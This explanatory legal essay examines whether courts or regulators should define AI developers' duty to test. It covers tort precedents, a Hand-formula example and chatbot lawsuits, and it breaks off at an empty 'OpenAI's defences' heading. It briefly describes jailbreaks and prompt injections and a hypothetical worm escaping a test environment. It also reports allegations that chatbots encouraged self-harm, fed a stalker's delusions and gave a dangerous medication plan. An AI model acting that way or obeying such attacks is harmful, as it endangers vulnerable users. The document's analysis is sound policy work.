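# Should courts or regulators set an AI developer's duty to test its products?

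## What is a duty to test, and who can impose one?

A duty to test is a legal obligation to look for a product's dangers, either with reasonable effort or by a method a regulator prescribes. Makers of drugs, medical devices and cars have long had such duties. AI developers also test their products before release and monitor them afterwards, but judges and lawmakers have not settled how much testing they must do or who decides. Courts can set the duty case by case, when an injured person sues, while legislatures and government agencies can set it in advance.

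The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Lawmakers often define them by the amount of computation used to train them, and a common threshold in US law is 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their generality makes the duty to test hard to define. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan contrasts them with narrow models, which might drive a car or diagnose a disease but not both. A carmaker knows roughly what people will do with a car, but a single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions, keep lonely people company and carry out long tasks by itself, so testers can't rely on a list of intended uses to decide when they have tested enough.

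### What testing a frontier model involves

Testers often begin with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. They give the model tasks, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or troubleshooting a dangerous laboratory procedure, and score the results. They may switch off the model's protections first, to learn how much damage someone who got past them could do. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to get the model to show it.

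In adversarial testing, usually called red-teaming, people or other AI models act as attackers. They write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads. Safeguard tests use many of the same techniques for the narrower purpose of finding out how well the model's refusals, filters and usage monitors hold up against a determined attacker. Risk depends on both the harm a model is capable of and the strength of its safeguards, so a developer that has tested only one of these knows only part of the risk.

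In a staged release, the developer tests a model by giving it to a small group, learning from what happens and widening access later. A US executive order of June 2026 builds on this practice for models with advanced hacking capabilities. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a group of "trusted partners" receives the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier version of the order proposed 90 days.

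Testing before release never covers everything that users will do. Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with drugs. Even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines, studies all the trial data carefully, new risks will almost certainly emerge once a larger and more varied population takes the drug. AI developers therefore monitor their models after release, watching for illicit requests and collecting reports of harm. But the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that usage monitoring is often infeasible for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users of these models can also remove the safeguards, often at little cost.

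AI products also change after they are tested. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were updating their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, almost every week, some to add a feature and some to fix a fault. Any of these small updates can invalidate earlier test results, which is the reason for retesting. Updates also make the duty harder to draft, because a duty to test "before release" must specify which updates count as a release. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, which would also cover models that the company uses only internally. Those models can cause harm too. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine researchers who prompt a new model to write a computer worm while assessing it. The worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines.

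### Control before harm and after it

Lawyers divide legal controls into those that apply before harm (ex ante) and those that apply after it (ex post). The main example of the second kind is tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Judges have made most of tort law in the United States and England.

Another hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues shows how a lawsuit can produce a duty to test. A company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a worm that causes millions of dollars of damage. Suppose a business whose machines the worm wrecked sues the developer for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. No statute required the developer to evaluate the model for misuse. The court starts from the general duty of care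 that everyone owes to people their activities foreseeably put at risk. The jury then decides whether a reasonably careful developer would have done more. If the jury thinks so, and the business proves the rest of its claim, the developer pays damages.

The judges' legal reasoning in a case, especially on appeal, guides later courts in the same state, and other developers' lawyers study it to learn what their clients must do to avoid paying damages. According to Sharkey, the rationale of the system is that producers test their products and add precautions before launch because they would otherwise pay for injuries afterwards. But the guidance can be limited. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that each of the fifty states has its own tort law.

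Regulation works in the opposite order. A legislature or agency writes down the duty, officials check whether companies comply, and a company that skips a required test can be fined even if nobody has been harmed. If no criminal ever uses the untested model, the developer was just as careless, but there is no tort claim because there is no victim. Under a regulation that required a misuse evaluation, the developer would have been in breach from the day of release. The duty is set and can be enforced before harm occurs, though a fine may still come some time after the breach. Fines go to the government, whereas damages go to the injured.

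### Four routes to a duty

Courts can impose a duty to test through judge-made law, without new legislation. US developers could be sued for negligence before any legislature had passed a law on frontier models, because the general duty of care already applied to them.

A legislature can also write the duty into a statute and rely on lawsuits to enforce it. California did so in 2025 with a statute on companion chatbots that lets people sue over certain injuries. A US Senate bill that year, the AI LEAD Act, proposed a federal right to sue AI developers. Ramakrishnan lists both measures. The legislature can give the right to sue to injured people or to a public official such as a state attorney general. Sometimes legislators leave the duty to judges and change only the rules of the lawsuit. Another California statute, for example, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that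 the AI acted autonomously.

A legislature can let a specialised agency write the rules, and the agency can then amend them without a new statute. For example, federal drug-labelling rules require manufacturers to add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking a drug to a serious hazard. Without waiting for a patient to sue, the agency can act against a manufacturer that fails to do so.

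Where the law requires approval before release, a developer must wait until an official agrees, and gaps in its evidence count against it. Under the other three routes, it may launch its product and answer for it later. The FDA requires approval for new drugs, and manufacturers must submit clinical trial results to get it. An equivalent for AI would be a licence to develop or deploy systems especially likely to threaten national security, which van der Merwe and colleagues list as one possible form of regulation.

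The US federal government has so far declined to require approval. The June 2026 order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes government review voluntary. Taft reports that the order's section on frontier models expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have imposed compulsory duties that are lighter than approval. Their frontier AI statutes, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

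Courts and regulators both have a role in all of these routes. Courts hear the suits that legislatures authorise, review the fines that companies contest and can set aside an agency's rule if the agency exceeded its powers. They can also hear challenges to the statutes themselves. The AI company xAI has sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the federal Department of Justice has intervened in the case, according to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm. In tort suits, courts often treat a defendant's breach of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that the plaintiff suffered. A statute that requires testing can therefore help an injured plaintiff even if its drafters intended only the government to enforce it.

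Lawsuits can also help inform regulators. In Sharkey's account of drug regulation, the prospect of lawsuits leads manufacturers to keep studying a drug after approval. They report what they learn to the FDA, which can then impose new requirements. Sharkey expects lawsuits over AI to similarly inform regulators who do not yet know enough to write good requirements.

### Precise rules and open standards

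Whoever states the duty must also choose how precisely to state it. A precise rule specifies in advance what developers must do. For example, a legislature might order them to run four named evaluations on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to file the results 30 days before release. An open standard, such as "reasonable care" in negligence law, describes the required conduct in general terms and leaves someone to decide later whether the company met it. A court applying reasonable care considers the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains.

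Precise rules are easy for both companies and regulators to check, but they go out of date quickly in a field that moves this fast. Ball gives the example of reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the main training run. Many of the legal thresholds designed before such models appeared would not have covered them, although the models were plainly at the frontier. A duty of reasonable care would have applied to their developers from the first day, but it would not have given them a clear idea of how much testing was enough. The AI Frontiers essay makes this complaint about several state bills, which use terms such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk" without specifying what they require or which firm in the supply chain must comply.

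Regulators set precise rules, but they also use open standards, as courts do. The drug-labelling duty, for example, depends on whether there is "reasonable evidence" of a hazard, which is open to dispute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is more open still. According to Fathom, a nonprofit that advocates the bill's approach, the bill has one overarching standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and does not fix a testing method.

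### Who should lead

The main proposals all give both courts and public officials a role, but they differ over which institution should do the most to make developers test their products.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that AI governance should rely mainly on liability after harm, with regulation filling the gaps. Courts would have the central role of making developers pay for harm, but Weil explicitly asks legislatures to enact the liability rules early rather than wait for judges to develop them.

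Ramakrishnan now holds that regulators should lead, because government bodies or independent experts need legal power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan explains the change of mind by saying that highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging, but still defends negligence as the best foundation for tort law's role.

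Sharkey wants both regulators and courts to have a role, as they do with drugs and medical devices. AI products would undergo stringent review before reaching the market, and people could sue over injuries the products cause afterwards.

Ball would give much of the work to private bodies that the government licenses and oversees. Developers who opt in and meet those bodies' standards would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. Later proposals call such a body an independent verification organisation, and their terms vary. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire one, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five of these organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely.

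## What testing does tort law require of manufacturers?

American tort law requires manufacturers to take reasonable care but doesn't list the tests they must run. Courts worked out what reasonable care means for testing in cases about physical things such as tugboats, asbestos and contraceptives. If someone sued a frontier AI developer for negligence, the court would start from the rules in those cases. It would also use them in a product liability suit if it accepted that an AI model is a product, which judges have only begun to decide.

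### How much care is reasonable

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds the evening before, early enough for the tugs to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Four other tows had already gone in after a milder forecast that morning. The captains of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither forecast because the only radios aboard were their own private sets, which were out of order.

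Only one tug line on that coast supplied radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, refused to treat this as a defence. He conceded that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but added that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. The tugs' owner was liable because a radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave the tugs a warning they could get in no other way.

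An AI developer therefore could not defend skipping an evaluation merely by showing that its competitors skip it too. Its defense would be weaker still if some competitors do run the evaluation, because Hand took the one tugboat line with radios as evidence that the rest were "too slack". The Supreme Court of Washington drew on Hand's opinion in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), where it held ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely test patients under forty.

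If custom does not settle which precautions a defendant should have taken, a court needs another way to decide, and Hand supplied one fifteen years later. In New York Harbor in January 1944, a tug's deckhand and an employee of the steamship company that had chartered the tug badly readjusted the ropes on a group of moored barges. Six barges drifted off, and one of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its owner sought compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless as well.

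In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three variables. They are the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula, and the court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. Most juries don't calculate anything either. The formula is still useful for testing because it shows what the two sides of a lawsuit have to argue about. The developer's burden includes the delay to a useful product as well as the cost of the tests. The other side of the inequality includes only the harm that the test would prevent, which is less than all the harm the product might do, since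 tests miss some flaws.

### What a manufacturer should have known

A manufacturer might argue that it did not know its product was dangerous, as the asbestos companies did in the case of Clarence Borel. Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969, developed asbestosis and then mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before the trial. The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. But an expert testified that dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects on people had appeared before 1935. From 1947, a body of industrial hygienists recommended limits on exposure to the dust. None of the companies had tested their products' effects on insulation workers or checked whether the workers' exposure exceeded those limits.

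In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court that covers Texas upheld a jury's verdict against the manufacturers. Judge Wisdom, writing for the court, held that a manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert" in its product. At a minimum, it must keep up with published science. It must also test and inspect the product itself, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and may not wait for outsiders to warn of a danger.

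The companies were liable for failing to warn Borel, and their duty to test helped determine which dangers they had to warn about. A seller must warn only of dangers it could reasonably foresee. Because the companies should have tested, the jury could treat the dangers that tests would have revealed as foreseeable, even if the companies did not know of them. Borel's claim was formally one of strict liability, which does not normally depend on carelessness, but Judge Wisdom acknowledged that the standard for missing warnings is essentially the same as in negligence.

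The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, later wrote this reasoning into its summary of the law. Its restatements do not bind any court, though many courts adopt them. The 1998 volume on product liability, part of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, sorts defects into three categories. Section 2, which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* quotes, defines them:

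- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
- It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative made it not reasonably safe.
- It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out made it not reasonably safe.

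Testing is no defence to a manufacturing defect. A carmaker that sells a car with a cracked axle is liable however many axles it inspected. For designs and warnings, testing matters because liability depends on which risks were foreseeable. Comment m, one of the explanatory notes to section 2, states that a manufacturer has a duty to perform reasonable testing before marketing a product. The seller is responsible for the risks that such testing would have revealed, whether or not it did the testing. A developer that never looked for such a risk is therefore in the same legal position as one that found it and released the model anyway.

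The duty covers only risks that reasonable testing could have found. In an asbestos case, California's supreme court ruled that a manufacturer can defeat a warning claim by proving that science could not have revealed the risk at the time (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Until 1998, Massachusetts courts judged warnings as if the manufacturer had known every risk. The state's highest court then abandoned that approach, though a few states kept it. AI developers would probably rely heavily on the defense that a risk was undiscoverable, because researchers are still working out how to test frontier models. A plaintiff would respond by citing evaluation methods that researchers had published before the model's release.

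### After the sale

Section 2 looks at the product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. A court might well treat each updated version of an AI model as a new distribution, and the duty of reasonable testing would then start again. For a version already in use, the relevant rule is section 10 of the same Restatement, on warnings after sale. A seller is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn if a reasonable seller would have warned, and that depends on four conditions:

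- The product is seriously dangerous, and the seller knows this or reasonably should know it.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume that they don't know of the risk.
- The seller can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Massachusetts adopted section 10 in *Lewis v. Ariens Company* (2001), a case that also shows the section's limits. In 1988 John Lewis lost four fingers in a snow blower that the Ariens Company had sold in 1966 and he had bought second-hand in 1982. Studies published in 1971 and 1975 had described snow blower accidents and recommended warnings. The trial judge ordered Ariens to pay $410,000, partly because it had never passed this information on to Lewis. Justice Cordy reversed the award, reasoning that no manufacturer could reasonably be expected to trace a second-hand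 buyer so many years later. He also noted that the duty covers substantial dangers and does not oblige sellers to tell customers about later safety improvements. Iowa has also adopted section 10, and other states weigh similar factors, but a federal appeals court predicted that Nebraska would recognise no such duty.

The cost of finding users, which decided the snow blower case, would be small for a developer that runs its model on its own servers. It has an account for every customer and can show them a notice the same day. A developer of open-weight models is closer to Ariens's position, since anyone may have a copy. But warnings are of little use against deliberate misuse. A criminal writing a computer worm will ignore them, and the developer cannot warn the worm's future victims because it cannot identify them.

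The law is less clear about how hard a seller must look for new dangers once the product is in use. The words "reasonably should know" imply some duty to look. New Jersey's statute similarly covers dangers that a manufacturer "reasonably should discover" after the sale, according to the law firm Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* (2016). But *Post-Sale Duties*, a guide from Medmarc, which insures medical device companies, explains that manufacturers need not monitor their products constantly, though they can't ignore problems that come to light. The Restatement's commentary makes an exception for makers of prescription drugs and medical devices, whom courts have traditionally required to keep testing and monitoring their products after sale. For most other products, sellers must investigate when they have reason to suspect a danger. An AI developer would probably have to investigate if it received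 several reports of the same dangerous behaviour, but might owe no further testing under this rule if it received none, even if its model had become much more widely used.

Tort law rarely requires a seller to recall a product. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to do so only if a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller begins one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. In 1993, Kansas judges likewise recognised a qualified duty to warn after sale but no duty to recall or refit. Bexis (2024), the pen name of a lawyer who defends drug and device makers, calls failure-to-recall claims among the most widely debunked in tort law. The rule makes sense for a tractor that the maker sold years ago and no longer controls. It fits a hosted AI model less well, because the developer continues to supply the model and can switch it off. A plaintiff could argue that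 a developer who keeps supplying a model after learning of a serious flaw is making new sales of a product it knows to be defective, and that section 11 therefore does not apply.

### Can a plaintiff sue over the missing test itself?

Injured people have often tried to bring "negligent failure to test" as a claim separate from claims about design or warnings, but many courts have refused to allow it. The decision that other courts cite most often is *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1989), about an intrauterine contraceptive device. The federal judge in Minnesota set aside the jury's verdict on the testing claim, reasoning that the purpose of testing is to discover dangers so that the manufacturer can change the product or warn people. Bexis (2007) quotes the judge's description of the duty to test as a "subpart" of the duties to design, manufacture and warn with care. If a product is well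 designed, properly made and sold with adequate warnings, the maker's failure to test it harms nobody.

In *Viguers v. Philip Morris* (2003), a cigarette case, a Pennsylvania appeals court also held that negligent failure to test "is not a viable cause of action". Bexis (2010) lists more than fifty such rulings. The list leaves out decisions that went the other way, so it can't show how the courts divide overall, but it does show how widely the idea has spread and how it affects verdicts. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court threw out a verdict because the jury had held the carmaker liable for inadequate testing while finding no defect in the car. The Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial in *Mercer v. Pittway* (2000), a smoke detector case, because the judge had let the jury consider negligent testing separately from the failure to warn.

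In all these states, juries can still hear evidence about testing. A New Jersey appeals court held in 1998 that inadequate testing may help explain why a design was defective. Massachusetts's highest court ruled the same year that inadequate testing is relevant to claims about design, manufacturing and warnings. A plaintiff may therefore tell the jury that the company never ran an obvious test, as long as the claim itself is about the defect.

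Some decisions do support a duty to test. The manufacturers in *Borel* objected that the trial judge had implied an "independent duty to test", and Judge Wisdom replied that the duty was well established. In the same year, another federal appeals court found in *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug* that a jury had enough evidence to conclude that a drug company had tested inadequately. *Avoiding product liability claims*, an article on how much testing is enough, cites *International Harvester v. Sharoff*, in which a third federal appeals court held a manufacturer liable after it had done only a visual inspection and spot check. In *Atkinson v. Luitpold* (2020), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania let a claim for negligent failure to test proceed under Texas law.

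These decisions support a separate claim for failure to test less than they first appear to. Borel won because nobody had warned him adequately, so he would have won under *Kociemba* as well. In 2010, a Pennsylvania appeals court declined to follow *Hoffman*, pointing out that a federal court's reading of state law did not bind it. The court in *Atkinson* decided only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue. That decision is also hard to reconcile with a 1997 ruling in which the Texas Supreme Court treated a negligent testing claim against a tobacco company as "inextricably intertwined" with the claim for failure to warn. The better reading is that manufacturers have a duty to test, but that a plaintiff usually can't win damages for its breach without also proving a defect or a missing warning.

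The disagreement matters most when nobody knows what the missing test would have shown. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a woman who had taken an oral contraceptive argued that the company should have run further clinical studies. The California court refused to presume that those studies would have linked the drug to her illness, and she lost. In a 1980 case about an anaesthetic, the Kansas Supreme Court had likewise held that a plaintiff must prove the omitted tests would have been effective. A separate duty to test would help such plaintiffs only if it also required the company that chose not to test to prove that testing would have made no difference. Judge Wisdom came close to this in *Borel*, writing that each manufacturer must show its conduct was "proportionate to the scope of its duty". Most later courts have left the burden with the injured person.

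### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering a $2 million test before releasing a model. There is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw. If it does, the test has a 60% chance of finding it. The flaw would cause $100 million of harm if it were not fixed.

Without the test, the expected harm is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. The test would prevent only the share that it catches:

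0.05 × 0.60 × $100 million = $3 million

The burden is $2 million and the expected saving is $3 million, so under Hand's formula reasonable care requires the test. A developer that skips the test is negligent even if it knows of no competitor that runs one.

The calculation assumes that the developer can repair the flaw at no cost. An expensive repair makes the test less valuable, but the test is still worth running if the repair costs less than about $33 million. The formula can also show when a developer may stop testing. Suppose the first test never raises false alarms and finds nothing. The chance of a flaw then falls from 5% to about 2%. A second, independent test with the same price and the same 60% success rate would prevent about $1.2 million of expected harm. That is less than the test's price, so reasonable care does not require the second test.

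A real jury would not have such neat figures. The parties' experts would dispute every figure, and a developer that had done little testing would have little evidence that a flaw was unlikely.

Now suppose that the developer skips the test, the flaw exists and it causes the $100 million of harm. An injured customer sues and persuades the jury that skipping the test was careless. The customer must still prove that this carelessness caused the injury, and the civil standard of proof is "more likely than not". The 5% chance of a flaw no longer matters, because everyone now knows that the flaw existed. Causation depends on whether the test would have found it. If the jury accepts that the test had a 60% chance of doing so, the customer meets the standard.

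A weaker test can give a different result because the two questions use different thresholds. In the table, only the test's chance of finding the flaw varies. The price stays at $2 million, the chance of a flaw at 5% and the harm at $100 million.

| Chance of finding the flaw | Expected harm prevented | Does reasonable care require the test? | Would it more likely than not have found the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
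| 30% | $1.5 million | No | No |
| 45% | $2.25 million | Yes | No |
| 60% | $3 million | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the developer should have run the test, but a plaintiff whose only evidence is the 45% figure would always lose. Many tests of AI models may likewise be worth their cost but more likely to miss a given flaw than to find it. A plaintiff could try to overcome this problem by showing that a careful developer would have run several such tests, which together would probably have caught the flaw.

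Courts in AI cases may also have better evidence than a percentage. If the developer has kept the version of the model that caused the harm, an expert can run the omitted test on it, whereas nobody can go back and run the clinical studies missing in *Jones*. The developer would object that a flaw is easy to find once one knows where it is, so the expert would have to show that a reasonable test designed without that knowledge would also have found it.

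A successful test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand reasoned that the captain would have heard the forecast with a working radio, and noted the *Montrose* captain's testimony that he would then have put in to shelter. In *Borel*, the verdict depended on the jury's finding that Borel would have avoided the danger if properly warned. In the example, if the developer could not have repaired the flaw but only warned its customers, and 80% of them would have heeded the warning, the chance that the test would have saved any particular customer is 60% of 80%, or 48%. Because that is below 50%, the claim fails unless the customer can offer evidence specific to them, as Borel's widow could with his testimony.

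The damages also cover only the loss that the precaution would have prevented. Hand let the owner of the *Anna C* recover the full cost of the collision, because an attendant on board could not have stopped the barge from drifting into the tanker. But he made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because an attendant would have noticed the leak and called for help. If $40 million of the harm in the example would have happened even with the test, the developer would owe at most the other $60 million.

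## What have courts said so far about AI developers' testing?

By early December 2026, no court had defined what counts as adequate testing of an AI model. Judges had allowed some claims against developers to go ahead, but the most detailed accounts of the testing came from people suing the developers, and no jury had weighed those accounts.

How much a ruling proves depends on when in the lawsuit the judge makes it. A suit begins with a complaint, which contains only allegations. The defendant then usually moves to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would lose even if every allegation were true, and the judge assumes they are true when deciding the motion. Evidence comes later, in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. A judge can still end the case after that, by summary judgment, if the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. The best-known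 ruling on a chatbot injury, from Florida, was on a motion to dismiss, before anyone had produced evidence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, began using it in April 2023 and grew deeply attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA.

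In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the case proceed, including the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for basing a duty on the company's control of its app. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Conway held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app, so they had to reduce it or make sure that someone took sufficient precautions. Testing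 could be one such precaution, but Conway did not discuss how much would have been enough.

The order does address what a developer learns from its own research. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not yet consider evidence of what either company had done about those concerns after 2021, which might have reversed the inference.

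The defendants argued against product liability on the ground that the app was a service. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, the chatbots' imitation of human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She did not extend this to complaints about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. She relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision that Lyft's app was a product. In that case, a Lyft driver allegedly distracted by the app had hit the plaintiff.

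The defendants also argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway let them assert their users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She thought they had relied on analogies to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. Goldman replies that strung-together words are speech by definition and that the real question is who is speaking.

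Goldman also thinks the line between an app's design and its expression is illusory, because nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what the app does. This objection matters for testing because most safety evaluations score a model's words. An age check is easy to separate from what a chatbot writes, but if a model gives dangerous advice after a long conversation, the defect is the words themselves. A court that applied Conway's distinction strictly could exclude from product liability the failures that testers look for. A plaintiff would answer that the training and safeguards behind the words are design choices.

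Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, before Conway or an appeals court could revisit these points. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement covered several families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that its details were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

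The order does not bind other courts, but lawyers take it seriously. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) contrast it with the prevailing theory that software is not a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, cites it as confirmation that courts are extending to chatbots an approach they first used for social media.

### What the ChatGPT suits allege

The complaints against OpenAI contain much more about testing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

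In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI cut short its testing of GPT-4o to beat a competitor. They say OpenAI had planned to release the model later in 2024, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new model on 14 May. According to the complaint, the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The Raines quote an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

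The Raines also allege that the schedule left no time to test whether OpenAI's instructions for the model conflicted with each other. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced its guidelines, which told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, with the Model Spec. According to the Raines, the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to assume that users had good intentions and not to ask them to clarify what they meant.

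The Raines' most specific allegation is that OpenAI ran the wrong kind of test. They infer from the GPT-5 system card, a safety report published in August 2025, that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o with single prompts, where testers asked one harmful question and recorded the answer. In this format GPT-4o scored 100% in a category covering instructions for self-harm. The same model scored 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations of several turns. On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

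If the inference is right, the Raines have evidence that plaintiffs in failure-to-test cases usually lack. The woman who sued over an oral contraceptive in *Jones* could not show what further studies would have found, whereas OpenAI has run a multi-turn test on GPT-4o and published the result. But the two scores do not prove the case, because the later test may have used harder questions as well as longer conversations. A test lasting several turns may also reveal little about how the model behaved with Adam, whose use of ChatGPT eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. The Raines would also have to persuade a jury that a careful developer would have run such a test in spring 2024, and that after a bad result OpenAI would have repaired the model or withheld it.

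Their other allegations concern monitoring after release. OpenAI's moderation software scored every message for signs of danger. According to the Raines, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The last photograph he uploaded showed his preparations for suicide, and the software scored it at 0% for self-harm risk. The flagged messages could help prove that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of the danger. The photograph's score suggests that the software also missed some signs of danger, a flaw that better testing might have revealed.

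Later plaintiffs have repeated and widened these claims. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) again accuses OpenAI of compressing months of testing into a week. The Raines attribute that account to press reports, so repeating it adds no independent evidence. Discovery could provide such evidence, since OpenAI would have to produce its testing schedules and results.

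Jane Doe's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which plaintiffs more often bring against someone who lends a car or a gun to an obviously dangerous person. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she had sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and she says the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up or restrict the man's account. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts. If her account is accurate, OpenAI learned of this danger from her notice and did not need a better test to find it.

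In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Many of the California cases will proceed together. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits on behalf of a 15-year-old who had killed himself and two people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. It expects the suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which deals with the design and deployment of GPT-4o. A ruling there on the model's testing could affect many families' claims.

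### OpenAI's defences

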